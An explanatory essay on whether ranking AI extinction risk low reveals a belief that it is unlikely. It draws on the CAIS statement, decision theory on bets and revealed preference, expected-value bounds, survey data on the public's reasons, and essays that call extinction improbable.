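# Do priority rankings reveal how likely people think AI extinction is?

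## What does it mean to read a probability off a priority ranking?

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. A priority ranking orders problems by how much money, work and attention they should get. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about where extinction risk belongs in that order. Some people rank it near the top. Others rank it below causes unrelated to AI, or below present harms (the damage that AI systems already do or are about to do, such as discrimination, surveillance, fraud and worse working conditions). Here, "skeptic" means anyone who ranks extinction risk low in this way, whatever their reason.

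Critics of the skeptics often infer that anyone who ranks human extinction below biased software must think extinction very unlikely. But a ranking expresses a view about what people should do, and a person can hold that view for reasons that have little to do with what they expect to happen.

Much of the literature is about "existential" risk, which is broader than extinction risk. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that philosophers also use the term for permanent collapse of civilization and unrecoverable dystopia, though the public dispute is mostly about extinction.

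### A priority without a probability

In the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, issued on May 30, 2023, the signatories declare in one sentence that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neither the sentence nor its short preamble contains a probability or a date. The preamble's stated purpose is to open up discussion and show how many experts take the most severe risks seriously.

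The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), issued the same day, made a different claim. Its headline presents "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War" as a warning from top scientists. That is a claim about how large the danger is, whereas the signatories had endorsed a view about what the world should work on.

Two days later, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier described his surprise at similar headlines in the *New York Times* and on the BBC. He had signed the statement, but he did not think that AI threatened human extinction. He had read the sentence as putting AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, and he thought society could surely spend as much effort on AI as on future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar". His case is limited as evidence because he also admitted that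 he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction". A careful reader would be unlikely to sign while giving extinction no chance at all, but could sign at 1 percent or at 50 percent, and the signature would not show which. Another signatory, Scott Niekum, who heads a lab for safe and aligned machine learning at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, seems to have signed without any figure in mind. In an NPR interview carried by Michigan Public (2023), he said that AI had progressed so fast that the threats were still uncalculated.

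A person's credence in a claim is the probability they give it, whether or not they state it as a number. People who rank extinction high have very different credences. *You Don't Have to Be an AI Doomer to Support AI Safety* argues for safety work from an estimate of 2.76 percent that AI will doom humanity within 15 years, which is low by the standards of people who do that work. *AI Might Kill Everyone* starts from a credence in doom of only a few percent and calls for more effort whatever the exact number. The pattern is similar among the general public. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, polled 2,407 US adults in June 2023 and estimated that 59 percent of the population agreed with the Center's statement. The median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 15 percent, and the most common answer was about 1 percent.

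So a high ranking shows rather little about how likely a person thinks extinction is, while a low ranking seems to show much more. If a probability of 2 or 3 percent is enough to put extinction high on the list, someone who ranks it low would seem to think it less likely than that.

### The inference in plain steps

In its everyday form the reasoning goes like this:

1. She ranks extinction risk below some other problem, for instance discriminatory hiring software.
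2. Extinction would be enormously worse than that other problem.
3. If she thought extinction at all likely, its size would have put it first.
4. So she must think it very unlikely.

The inference fails without step 2, because a low ranking alone doesn't show that someone thinks a risk is improbable. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, quotes Hinton as saying that the replacement of humans by a smarter digital intelligence is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, even though these "are happening now". Hinton ranks bias lower, despite regarding it as certain, because he thinks it is the smaller harm. A skeptic who ranks extinction low can't explain her ranking the same way unless she denies that the death of everyone is worse than the other items on her list, and hardly anyone denies that.

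Step 3 also assumes that people rank problems by multiplying how bad they are by how probable they are. About 8 billion people are alive, so a 1 percent chance that all of them die amounts to 80 million deaths on average over the possible outcomes, without counting any value placed on future generations. A skeptic who accepts both the 1 percent and this method would find it very hard to justify ranking extinction low.

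In *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, Nanda reasoned from probability to priority. He argued that a chance of at least 1 percent of existential catastrophe from AI in his lifetime, together with at least 0.1 percent from biology, is enough to justify the main practical conclusions of effective altruism (EA), a movement that looks for the places where money and work do the most good. Newcomers to EA, he argued, therefore need no theory about future generations. His claim implies the critics' inference that anyone who rejects the conclusions must reject the numbers.

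Or they may reject the conditional, as one commenter did in the discussion under *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”* on the Effective Altruism Forum. The commenter wrote that people in the field disagree about whether most of what passes for safety research lowers the probability of a bad outcome, and that many believe incautious work makes matters substantially worse. The commenter added that someone who already works on factory farming will reply that their own cause is important and neglected too.

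We can make this objection precise with two quantities that the everyday inference leaves out. Marginal value is the good done by one more unit of money or work, given what people already spend. Tractability is the fraction of a risk that one more unit of effort would remove. If a research program removed a hundredth of the 1 percent risk, to use an illustrative figure, it would lower the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points and save 800,000 lives in expectation. If it removed only a millionth of the risk, it would save 80, and plenty of ordinary programs at the same cost might do better. The credence in extinction is 1 percent in both cases. Because the expected benefit depends on probability multiplied by tractability, a low rank limits the product but doesn't show which factor is small.

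### Who reasons this way

Few people spell out the inference from priorities to probabilities, but it shapes how they argue. Häggström, a mathematician by training who has written on AI risk for more than a decade, treats whether existential risk is real as a core issue in the dispute between AI ethics, which deals mainly with present harms, and AI safety, which deals mainly with AI systems powerful enough to escape human control. He thinks ethicists who oppose concern about existential risk should explain why they find it negligible or nonexistent. They rarely do, and when they do he finds their arguments weak, so he turns to psychology to explain their attitude. A stronger view in the debate is that agreement about the size of the risks would end the disagreement about priorities.

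Häggström's demand is fair against some opponents, because they have made a claim about probability themselves and nobody needs to infer it from their ranking. He quotes Meredith Whittaker, who called the risk a "ghost story", which is a claim about likelihood. Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who called the destruction of humanity by AI "very unlikely and speculative" and complained that the idea takes the focus away from things that matter now.

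The inference matters for people who rank extinction low but do not call it improbable. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) acknowledges that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks, but still recommends that researchers with limited resources address more urgent harms first. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued similarly in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, their reply to the Center's statement. They granted that the advances of that year had perhaps raised the probability that some future system would go rogue and kill everyone. But they were not convinced that reducing this risk is a global priority, because other AI risks are "as important, and are much more urgent". The everyday inference is that they must think the probability is tiny. They say only that it had perhaps risen, not how high it was, so we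 cannot tell from their text whether they do.

Lazar and colleagues make much the same inference about the signatories, but from their conduct. They argue that the company heads should shut down their data centers at once if they believe that existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out. They conclude that most signatories believe runaway AI is some way off. Schneier, who had signed, agreed with this description. In general, though, inferring beliefs from conduct is no safer than the critics' inference. The head of a company might think the danger is close and keep building for fear that a less careful competitor would otherwise take the lead. His conduct would then reflect what he expects of his competitors as well as what he expects of AI.

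### Problems, policies and a person's own work

A further difficulty is that people use the word "priority" for rankings of different things.

People who rank priorities may be ranking problems, as Lazar and colleagues do when they define global priorities as the most important and urgent problems that humanity faces. Inferring probability from rank fits this kind of ranking best, because severity and probability are the obvious grounds for placing a problem. But urgency also depends on timing, so two equally severe and equally probable risks can rank differently if one could happen next year and the other only after a scientific advance that nobody can foresee.

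They may be ranking policies, meaning courses of action. MINT Lab's *Response to Statement on Existential Risk*, a short notice from Lazar's research group, sums up the essay as arguing that the best way to avoid existential risk is to build research communities that work on better-understood risks from concrete AI systems. Someone who accepts this will rank direct work on rogue superintelligence low, but may rank extinction as high among problems as any signatory does. (The essay itself goes further and says that present risks should be the priority.) Rethink Priorities' poll report draws the same distinction, warning that people who agree with the Center's statement may not support specific policies that would make AI risk a comparable priority to pandemics, and that people may support particular measures without thinking AI is a comparable concern.

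People who rank priorities may also be ranking tasks for themselves. Personal priority concerns what one person or institution should work on, while social priority concerns what society as a whole should spend on. Häggström reports that his work in AI ethics has mostly been teaching and committee duties, and that his intellectual contributions are mainly in AI safety. This doesn't show that he thinks biased algorithms are unlikely. Likewise, we shouldn't infer that a bias researcher thinks AI extinction is unlikely just because she never works on it, at least until she says something about what others should do.

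A sentence such as "we should focus on the harms of today" can express any of these rankings. To infer a probability from it, a reader first has to find out what the speaker was ranking and who "we" are.

### Four explanations and a test

Skeptics can dispute the inference from their low ranking of AI extinction to a belief that it is very unlikely. They may say that people can do little about the risk, so further effort would do more good elsewhere. They may say that the work belongs to someone else, such as a government or a specialized institute, and that their ranking covers only their own share. They may deny that the causes compete for one budget, in which case ranking one above another takes nothing from either. Or they may refuse to give a probability, arguing that nobody has the evidence to estimate one for an event of this kind.

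The claim that talk of AI extinction draws attention or resources away from present harms, known as the distraction claim, is related to the question of a common budget. Swoboda and colleagues' formal version of the argument needs premises about hype, corporate influence and legislation, but none about how likely extinction is. They reject the argument partly because attention and resources "are not always zero-sum". A person could accept or reject it whatever probability they assign to extinction.

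Each explanation may be sincere and even correct. A critic can accept it and still ask whether the skeptic now needs no claim about probability, or needs one about something else. The skeptic's remaining commitment is the probability claim she must still accept after the critic has fully granted her explanation.

Suppose a town councillor ranks flood defenses below road repairs, and a resident accuses her of thinking that floods are unlikely. She might answer that the proposed wall would not hold. If the resident accepts this, she no longer has to believe that floods are unlikely, but she does have to believe that the wall would probably fail in one. She might instead answer that her list covers only works the council may legally carry out, and that another authority is responsible for flood defenses. This explains the list without any claim about probability, because she could draw up the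 same list whether she expected a flood every year or never. But if she added that the town is safe in the other authority's hands, she would be making a new claim about probability.

The resident would need different evidence to argue with each councillor. Rainfall records could count against the one who thought floods improbable, but they are irrelevant to the one who doubts the wall would work. For her, the resident would need an engineer's assessment of the wall.

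## When does a ranking fix a probability, and when does it only limit one?

A ranking of causes by marginal value compares products of several quantities. Let m be the marginal value of work on extinction, p the probability of extinction, s its badness, and e its tractability. Then

m = p × s × e

Suppose a skeptic ranks extinction below a rival cause whose marginal value is m′. If she ranks causes by marginal value, she must think that p × s × e is smaller than m′. Dividing both sides by s × e gives

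p < m′ / (s × e)

So her ranking sets an upper limit on her credence, and any credence below the limit fits the ranking equally well. The height of the limit depends on s, e and m′, and the ranking reveals none of these. (The formula also assumes that marginal value rises in proportion to probability, which is not true of every risk.)

### The limit in numbers

As an illustration, suppose that one unit of effort is $1 million, that spending this sum on the rival cause averts 100 deaths, and that extinction would kill the 8 billion people now alive.

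If $1 million removes 1 part in 100,000 of the extinction risk, s × e is 80,000 and p must be below 0.125 percent. A critic who knew that the skeptic accepted these figures could fairly say that she thinks extinction is very unlikely. If $1 million removes only 1 part in a million, the limit rises to 1.25 percent, which is no longer a tiny probability for the death of everyone. At 1 part in 100 million, the limit is 125 percent, so the ranking doesn't limit p. Even someone who was certain that AI would kill everyone would rank extinction below the rival, because $1 million would avert 80 deaths in expectation if spent on extinction risk and 100 if spent on the rival.

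Two people can therefore share a ranking but disagree widely about how likely extinction is and how much money reduces the risk. One gives extinction a probability of 0.1 percent and thinks $1 million removes 1 part in 100,000 of that risk, so she expects it to avert 80 deaths. Another gives extinction a probability of 50 percent but thinks the same money removes only 1 part in 100 million of the risk, so he expects it to avert 40. Both prefer the rival cause, even though their probabilities of extinction differ by a factor of 500.

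The limit on a skeptic's probability of extinction has to be calculated from her own figures. If a critic accepts the first value of e and applies it, without saying so, to a skeptic who accepts the last, he will conclude that she puts the probability of extinction below 0.125 percent when she may put it at 50 percent. His arithmetic is correct, but he has combined her ranking with his own view of safety research.

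The inequality reverses for anyone who ranks extinction above the rival. They must think that p is greater than m′ / (s × e), which is 0.125 percent at 1 part in 100,000. Credences of 1 percent and 50 percent are both well above that.

To fix p, we need a rival that the skeptic values exactly as much as work on extinction. The inequality then becomes an equation, which we can solve if we also know s, e and m′. Without an exact match, a longer list of causes can still bound p from above and below. Suppose she ranks extinction below a program that averts 100 deaths per $1 million but above one that averts 10, and accepts the middle value of e. Her credence then lies between 0.125 and 1.25 percent. Each further cause that she places close to extinction narrows this interval, though an error in e shifts both ends together.

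The rival's marginal value, m′, is often just as hard to establish. A program against biased hiring software averts few deaths, and its benefits are fair treatment and income for people who would otherwise lose out. To estimate m′, the critic has to convert these benefits into the unit he uses for extinction, and the skeptic may reject his conversion rate. If she gives extra weight to harms to people who are already badly off, m′ rises and the limit on p rises in proportion.

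If she ranks problems by their size and not by what more money could do about them, tractability drops out of the calculation. A rival problem that will certainly kill a million people has an expected cost of a million lives, so someone who ranks extinction below it must put p under 1,000,000 / 8,000,000,000, or 0.0125 percent. This limit is tight, and doubts about safety research cannot loosen it. It does not hold for someone who also counts urgency, as Lazar and colleagues do.

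### How bad extinction is

Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be worse than the harms ranked above it, but the limit on p depends on how many times worse, and people's answers to that differ widely.

Eight billion includes only people alive today. Counting future people raises s and so lowers the limit on p, by an amount that depends on how long humanity would last if it survived the present danger. If each later century brought 10 billion births and a 20 percent chance of extinction from some other cause, humanity would complete four more centuries on average. Averting extinction now would then save 8 billion present lives and 40 billion future ones, so s would be 48 billion, six times the original figure. Someone who expects the later risks to largely disappear could easily put s at a trillion or far more. The table gives the limit on p for each of these values, with the rival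 still averting 100 deaths per $1 million.

| Share of the risk that $1 million removes | s = 8 billion lives | s = 48 billion lives | s = 1 trillion lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.125% | 0.02% | 0.001% |
| 1 in a million | 1.25% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 million | no limit | 21% | 1% |

In the bottom row, only the number of people who count has changed, but a ranking that was compatible with certain extinction now implies a credence below 1 percent. A critic who thinks about the very long term may therefore infer a startlingly low probability from a ranking that the skeptic reached by thinking about people alive today, when their real disagreement may be about ethics.

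Some people also discount very small probabilities so that remote possibilities with huge stakes don't dominate every decision. A skeptic might treat any probability below 1 in 10,000 as zero. With a trillion lives at stake and the most optimistic value of e, the formula put her credence in extinction below 1 in 100,000. But under her rule, extinction has no weight once its probability falls below 1 in 10,000, so her ranking shows only that her credence is below 1 in 10,000, a limit ten times looser. The rule makes no difference in the column for 8 billion lives, where the limits are already above her threshold.

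She might instead apply the rule to the change in risk that her $1 million makes. If that sum removes one millionth of the risk, the change can never exceed 1 in a million, even if extinction is otherwise certain. She would ignore it whatever p was, so her ranking would put no limit on her credence. A critic can reasonably reply that small contributions add up. Ten thousand such grants, or $10 billion, would remove about 1 percent of the risk, and if the risk is 10 percent, they would lower it by 1 in 1,000, well above her threshold. But this is an objection to her decision rule and gives no evidence about her credence.

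### Bets with the prize held fixed

Some preferences reveal probabilities, and philosophers and statisticians have worked out when they do. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, proposed a method in his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*. According to *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, he began with conditional prospects, options that bring one thing if a proposition is true and another if it is false. He then looked for a proposition that the person thinks is as likely to be true as false and that is "ethically neutral", meaning that its truth makes no difference to her in itself.

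A coin toss will usually work. If she prefers a holiday to a book, but does not mind whether heads brings the holiday and tails the book or the other way round, she must think heads and tails equally likely. Ramsey can then use the coin to measure how much she values other things. If she is indifferent between a bicycle for certain and a toss for the holiday or the book, the bicycle lies halfway between them in value. Further comparisons fill in the scale. He turns last to the proposition whose probability he wanted. Suppose the book is worth 0 to her and the holiday 100. If she is indifferent between something worth 30 and a ticket that brings the holiday if it rains tomorrow and the book if it stays dry, her credence in rain is 30 percent.

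Ramsey's method depends on measuring what a person values before inferring what she believes. Critics of a low ranking usually skip the first step.

The American statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theorem is the standard version of this approach, started from comparisons between events. Suppose we offer someone a choice between $100 if the river floods this year and $100 if she draws a red ball from an urn in which 5 of the 100 balls are red. If she prefers to bet on the flood, then p × v is greater than 0.05 × v, where p is her probability of a flood and v is the value of $100 to her. Because the prize is the same in both bets, v cancels, and she must think a flood is more than 5 percent likely. We can then raise the proportion of red balls until she no longer minds which bet she gets, and that proportion is her credence in a flood.

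Savage needed some assumptions for this to work in general. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) examines two of them. The first is that changing the size of the prize doesn't change which event a person prefers to bet on. The second is that if she prefers one prize to another, she still prefers it whichever event occurs. Baccelli points out that a perfectly reasonable person can violate the first assumption. The measurement depends on it, but someone who violates it may still have coherent beliefs.

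His main example comes from a letter the mathematician Robert Aumann wrote to Savage. Mr. Smith knows a good deal about surgery, and his wife is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. She wants his expert opinion, so a decision theorist offers him bets on the outcome. Suppose he thinks success and failure equally likely, but would be too devastated by her death to care about money. He will bet everything on success, and Savage's method will assign failure a probability of zero. In a milder version, her death would halve his enjoyment of everything. He then bets as if success were twice as likely as failure, so the method assigns success a probability of two thirds.

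In both versions Mr. Smith's choices satisfy all of Savage's assumptions, so the theorist cannot tell from his bets that the answer is wrong. The choices fit either an even chance with a changed attitude to money or a lopsided chance with an unchanged attitude. Baccelli concludes that when we cannot rule out such changes in value, we can safely infer from bets only that a person gives an event some probability above zero if she cares which prize she would get should it happen.

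Human extinction resembles the devastated husband's case, except that the prize loses its value for everyone. Nobody will be alive to collect on a ticket that pays out after extinction, so people who care only about the money have no reason to buy one, whether they think the chance of extinction is 1 percent or 50 percent. According to the abstract of *Subjectively Expected State-Independent Utility on State-Dependent Consequence Domains* (1997), Savage's framework assumes that the same consequences are available whatever happens, which "makes no sense" where there is a risk of death. One way around this is to pay the person who expects extinction $100 now, in return for her promise to repay a larger sum if humanity still exists in 2040. But the terms she accepts will also depend on how badly she needs cash today and how likely she thinks anyone is to enforce the debt.

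Baccelli discusses a more formal solution, a theorem by Edi Karni and David Schmeidler. It recovers the beliefs of someone like Mr. Smith, but only by using preferences that go beyond any choice he could actually make. The 1997 paper similarly relies on decisions in which events have hypothetical probabilities. Baccelli argues that every complete solution must go beyond choices in some similar way. If he is right, even an ideal record of how a person spends her money might not be enough to determine what she believes, and a ranking of causes contains far less information than such a record.

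### Choice, belief and preference

The philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman reached a related conclusion in arguing against revealed preference theory, which *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) defines as the view that preferences are just patterns in what people choose. *Taking Preferences Seriously*, Decancq's review of Hausman's 2012 book *Preference, Value, Choice and Welfare*, quotes his best-known example. Romeo could elope with Juliet, but he takes poison because he mistakenly believes she is dead. If choice defined preference, we would have to say that he preferred death to a life with her, which is plainly false.

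Hausman criticized inferring preferences from choices, and inferring beliefs from choices has the same problem. When Romeo drinks the poison, the audience can tell that he believes Juliet is dead, because it already knows how much he wants to live with her. An onlooker who knew nothing of his feelings could not tell whether he believed she was dead, or knew she was alive and had other reasons to die. Choice depends on both belief and preference, so we can infer one from a choice only if we already know the other.

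Decancq, an economist, doubts that the example matters much to his colleagues' daily work. They mostly apply revealed preference in settings where beliefs stay fixed, so a change in what people choose reflects a change in what they want or can afford. His doubt seems reasonable for shoppers who know the price of bread. It doesn't help in the dispute over AI, where the critic is trying to discover beliefs about probability and the parties' values differ too.

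Philosophers have recently begun to defend revealed preference theory again, and Beck argues against their defenses. In one of his examples, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste because she believes it is avocado cream. Anyone who concluded that she likes eating wasabi by the spoonful would make poor predictions about her next meal. Economic models also commonly represent beliefs and preferences by separate functions, which would be odd if a record of choices fully described preferences. Even if Beck is wrong and a preference is only a pattern in choice, the critic gains nothing. A skeptic's preference for the rival cause would just be the fact that she funds it first, and the critic would still have to find out why.

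### Why a ranking of causes is not a bet

When someone chooses between two bets with the same prize, the value of the prize cancels, so the choice depends only on which bet they think is more likely to win. Hardly anything cancels in a ranking of causes, because the causes differ in several ways at once. Ranking extinction against biased hiring reflects how probable each one is, how bad it is, and how much of the harm another $1 million would prevent.

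Baccelli describes betting as a minimal form of action, because the bettor hopes to profit from the way the world goes and does not try to change it. A person who ranks causes does want to change it, so the ranking also depends on tractability, which the price of a bet does not reflect. For example, a councillor deciding whether to build a flood wall has to consider whether it would hold, but someone betting on a flood does not.

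Some rankings reveal more about probability than others. Suppose two asteroids of equal size might hit the Earth, and the same spacecraft could deflect either with the same chance of success. Anyone who would send it to the first asteroid must think that one is more likely to hit, because the two impacts would be equally bad and equally preventable.

Comparing two routes to extinction meets half of this condition. If someone ranks extinction from AI below extinction from an engineered pandemic, the stakes, s, are the same in both cases (8 billion lives, plus any future people she counts), so they cancel. Her ranking then implies only that p × e, the probability times the share of the risk that money removes, is smaller for AI than for the pandemic. If she thinks money spent against pandemics removes ten times as large a share of the risk, she can consistently believe that AI is nine times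 as likely as a pandemic to kill everyone. If she thinks the two are equally tractable, her ranking does show that she considers AI less likely to kill everyone, but not how likely she thinks either is. A critic who wants to learn about probabilities would do better to ask about this pair than about extinction and hiring software.

### Writing the likelihood down

Risk managers in companies and public bodies usually write down a risk's likelihood before they set its priority, so they don't have to infer the likelihood from the priority. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, recommend this practice to both sides of the AI dispute. The Institute of Risk Management, a professional body, defines risk as the combination of an event's probability and its consequence, and its practitioners often plot risks on a matrix with likelihood on one axis and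 impact on the other. Before plotting a risk, they assess the magnitude of the event, its impact on the organization, its likelihood, and the scope for further improvement in control. The last of these is close to what e measures.

Sætra and Danaher place several AI risks on a matrix of likelihood and impact for society as a whole. They put runaway AI that causes human extinction under low likelihood and very high impact, bias and discrimination under extremely high likelihood and lower impact, and the environmental effects of data centers under high likelihood and medium or low impact. They stress that these placements are hypothetical and that proper analysis might move any of them. Still, because the matrix has a separate axis for likelihood, a reader can see what likelihood they gave to extinction without knowing how they would divide a budget.

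The likelihood she reads from the matrix is coarse. "Low" is a band, and unless the people who drew the matrix attach numbers to it, it could cover both 0.01 percent and 5 percent. In the illustrative calculation above, with 8 billion lives at stake and the middle value of e, the limit is 1.25 percent, so extinction would rank below the rival at 0.01 percent and above it at 5 percent. A matrix therefore shows what its makers believe more directly than a ranking does, but it is not always precise enough to settle where the risk should rank.

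The method also depends on people's willingness to use it. Sætra and Danaher acknowledge that existential threats are very hard to evaluate with the traditional tools, and that some scholars see choosing which risks to quantify as a political act. They do not expect the fiercest critics of extinction talk to agree on a matrix with people whose motives they distrust.

Even when an organization uses the method, its response to a risk is a poor guide to how likely it thinks the risk is. The standard responses are to tolerate a risk, treat it, transfer it to someone else, or terminate the activity that causes it, and managers choose among them only after they have assessed the likelihood. Sætra and Danaher give the example of a company that acknowledges the Center for AI Safety's warning and decides to tolerate the risk for now. An outsider who saw only that the company was doing nothing might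 conclude that it thought extinction almost impossible, but an auditor with access to the matrix could check whether it did.

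## What reasons do people give for ranking AI extinction low?

Working out what people believe from how they would divide a budget is hard, and asking them is often simpler. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a 2023 US study of people's views on the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement. The researchers recruited 1,101 adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants read the statement, said whether they agreed with it, and briefly explained their answer in writing.

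About 31 percent, or 342 people, disagreed, and the researchers analyzed only their explanations. One researcher sorted the answers into themes, and a second reviewed the sorting and coded the answers again. An answer could count under several themes, so the shares add to more than 100 percent. The researchers did not weight the figures to match the US population, and half of those who disagreed were 30 or younger.

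| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | Typical reason |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | 36% | Climate change, war or pandemics matter more |
| Not extinction | 23.4% | AI will not wipe out humanity |
| Not yet | 21.6% | AI is not advanced enough to be a threat now |
| Control | 8.8% | People program AI and can switch it off |
| Benefits | 8.8% | AI will do a lot of good |
| Not capable | 5.0% | AI is not intelligent, sentient or autonomous enough |
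| Science fiction | 2.9% | The fear comes from films |
| Not physical | 0.6% | AI has no body |

These figures give less support than they first seem to for skeptics who object when critics infer a probability from their ranking. The most common reason was about priorities, and only 23.4 percent of those who disagreed wrote that AI would not cause extinction. But the researchers coded only what people explicitly wrote. For example, they would not have counted "AI is nothing to worry about" under "not extinction", although whoever wrote it presumably expects humanity to survive. People who wrote that AI will stay under control, lacks the necessary abilities or belongs in science fiction were also mostly explaining why they thought a catastrophe unlikely. Adding the control, capability, science fiction and body themes brings the total to 40.7 percent, assuming nobody gave two of these reasons.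 The true share is between 23.4 and 40.7 percent, before counting any beliefs about likelihood among the people who named other priorities.

### What "other priorities" covers

Some people rank AI extinction low because they see other risks as more urgent. One respondent called the other risks "more pressing right now", and another ranked AI lower because it is "not something that is actively happening". Someone could give either reason and still think AI will probably kill everyone by the end of the century, if they also think work on it can wait.

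Other answers compare AI with other threats. One respondent wrote that pandemics and nuclear war are much more dangerous than an AI takeover, and another that pandemics and wars over resources are "much more realistic threats". The second respondent was comparing likelihood. The first probably was too, because although "dangerous" could refer to severity, no pandemic or war could kill more people than extinction would.

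The two comparisons can also overlap. One respondent said environmental change will make humans extinct "way way sooner" than AI could, which compares dates but also implies that climate change is more likely to be what kills us. Many Americans see other threats as possible causes of extinction too. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,128 adult citizens, respondents could choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war was the choice of 55 percent, while 34 percent chose climate change and 26 percent chose a pandemic. For people who think climate change could cause extinction, ranking it above AI is largely a judgment about which is more likely to do so, although money might also reduce one risk more than the other.

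Rethink Priorities did not divide the 36 percent into these groups, so we cannot tell how many people were comparing likelihoods. However, 7.9 percent of those who disagreed both named other priorities and said that AI was not yet a threat. They make up more than a fifth of everyone who named other priorities.

Many respondents objected specifically to the statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which probably also made the category larger. Some of them might still support action on AI.

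Reasons also varied with age. Among the younger half of those who disagreed, 43.3 percent named other priorities, compared with 27.8 percent of the older half. Older respondents more often wrote that AI would not cause extinction (28.4 against 19.1 percent), though this difference was barely statistically significant. The researchers had not planned either comparison in advance and wanted larger studies to confirm them. If the pattern holds, a low ranking is more likely to reflect disbelief in AI extinction when it comes from an older person.

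The themes did not include the view that little can be done about the risk, or that dealing with it is someone else's job. The closest quoted remark came from a respondent who thought that whatever AI becomes is "inevitable", and the researchers filed it under benefits. People may still hold such views, since a short written answer leaves little room for them. The study also excluded anyone who neither agreed nor disagreed or who chose "don't know", and some of them may have felt unable to judge how likely extinction is.

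### Reasons that depend on the date

People who said "not yet" gave different reasons. One thought any risk was "years, decades, if not a century off". Another remembered writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that 39 years had passed. A third couldn't get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take down text messages reliably.

The researchers were struck by how many people went straight from "AI cannot do this now" to "we need not worry about it now". That conclusion follows only with further premises, such as that AI will not become capable soon, or that people will have time to respond once it does. Both are claims about probability. A respondent who says "not yet" can therefore accept that extinction is fairly likely in the long run, but she must still think it unlikely to happen before we are ready.

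These answers date from 2023 and may no longer describe what the public thinks. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

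People with this kind of concern may still rank AI extinction low. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll on the risks from the growth of AI, a third of respondents saw a high risk of human extinction. Larger shares saw a high risk for every other item in the poll, including hacking (73 percent) and job losses (65 percent), according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (October 2026). In The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a quarter of registered voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not list AI among their top two issues.

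These polls measure concern but do not explain it. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* asked people for reasons in their own words, but about the risks and benefits of AI in general. Those who rated AI negatively most often said that it erodes human abilities and connections.

People may also be wrong about their own reasons. Rethink Priorities warns that the written answers could be rationalizations, and that someone might still disagree with the statement after hearing a good reply to her stated objection. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) discusses psychological barriers that could keep people from engaging with warnings of extinction. One is mortality avoidance, the tendency to turn away from thoughts of death, which could make a person ignore a risk that she would call likely if pressed. Another is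 exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how quickly steady percentage growth adds up. A person who underestimates how fast AI is improving will also think the danger is further off. Unlike mortality avoidance, this bias would explain why she thinks extinction is unlikely, so the critics would still be right that she thinks so.

### Experts who say that extinction is unlikely

Some experts say directly that they think AI extinction is unlikely, so we don't have to infer it from their rankings. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues call extinction from a rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario", though "not an impossibility". Three of the four are academics in Montreal who work on AI and related fields, and the other is a vice president at Google.

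The essay starts from the ways one species has driven another extinct: competing with it for resources, hunting or consuming it, or changing its environment. It argues that AI is not in a position to do any of these. People supply AI with its electricity, chips and data centers, so a superintelligent system would have good reason to keep people alive until mining, shipping, power generation and chip manufacture could all run without them. Such a system could kill on a huge scale if governments gave it control of weapons of mass destruction, but people could see that coming and refuse. The essay calls such moments checkpoints, but they make extinction less likely only if people recognize them and act in time, which the essay mostly assumes.

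Governments can pass only so many laws a year, and researchers can study only so many problems. The essay's four authors point out that a large asteroid could also end humanity, yet society spends little on preventing an impact because one is improbable. They reject the reply that extinction is so bad that even the smallest chance of it should come first. They compare this reply to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. They do not want research on extinction to stop, but they do not think it should be a global priority.

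Their low ranking of AI extinction depends on the low probability they assign to it. Money and attention are scarce, so some problem has to rank low, but scarcity doesn't show that it should be extinction. If they thought the chance was 20 percent, the comparison with asteroids would no longer support their ranking.

Richards and colleagues suspect that most AI researchers would not want to halt all AI research or bomb data centers, and conclude that these researchers must, at some level, regard extinction as a distant prospect. This inference has the same weakness as others drawn from conduct, because a researcher might oppose bombing data centers on the grounds that it would kill people and probably fail to stop AI development, even if she thought extinction was likely.

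In an April 2024 interview with the Spanish newspaper *El País*, Melanie Mitchell called the destruction of humanity "very unlikely and speculative." Her reason, as Swoboda and colleagues quote her, was that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone. She then added the distraction claim.

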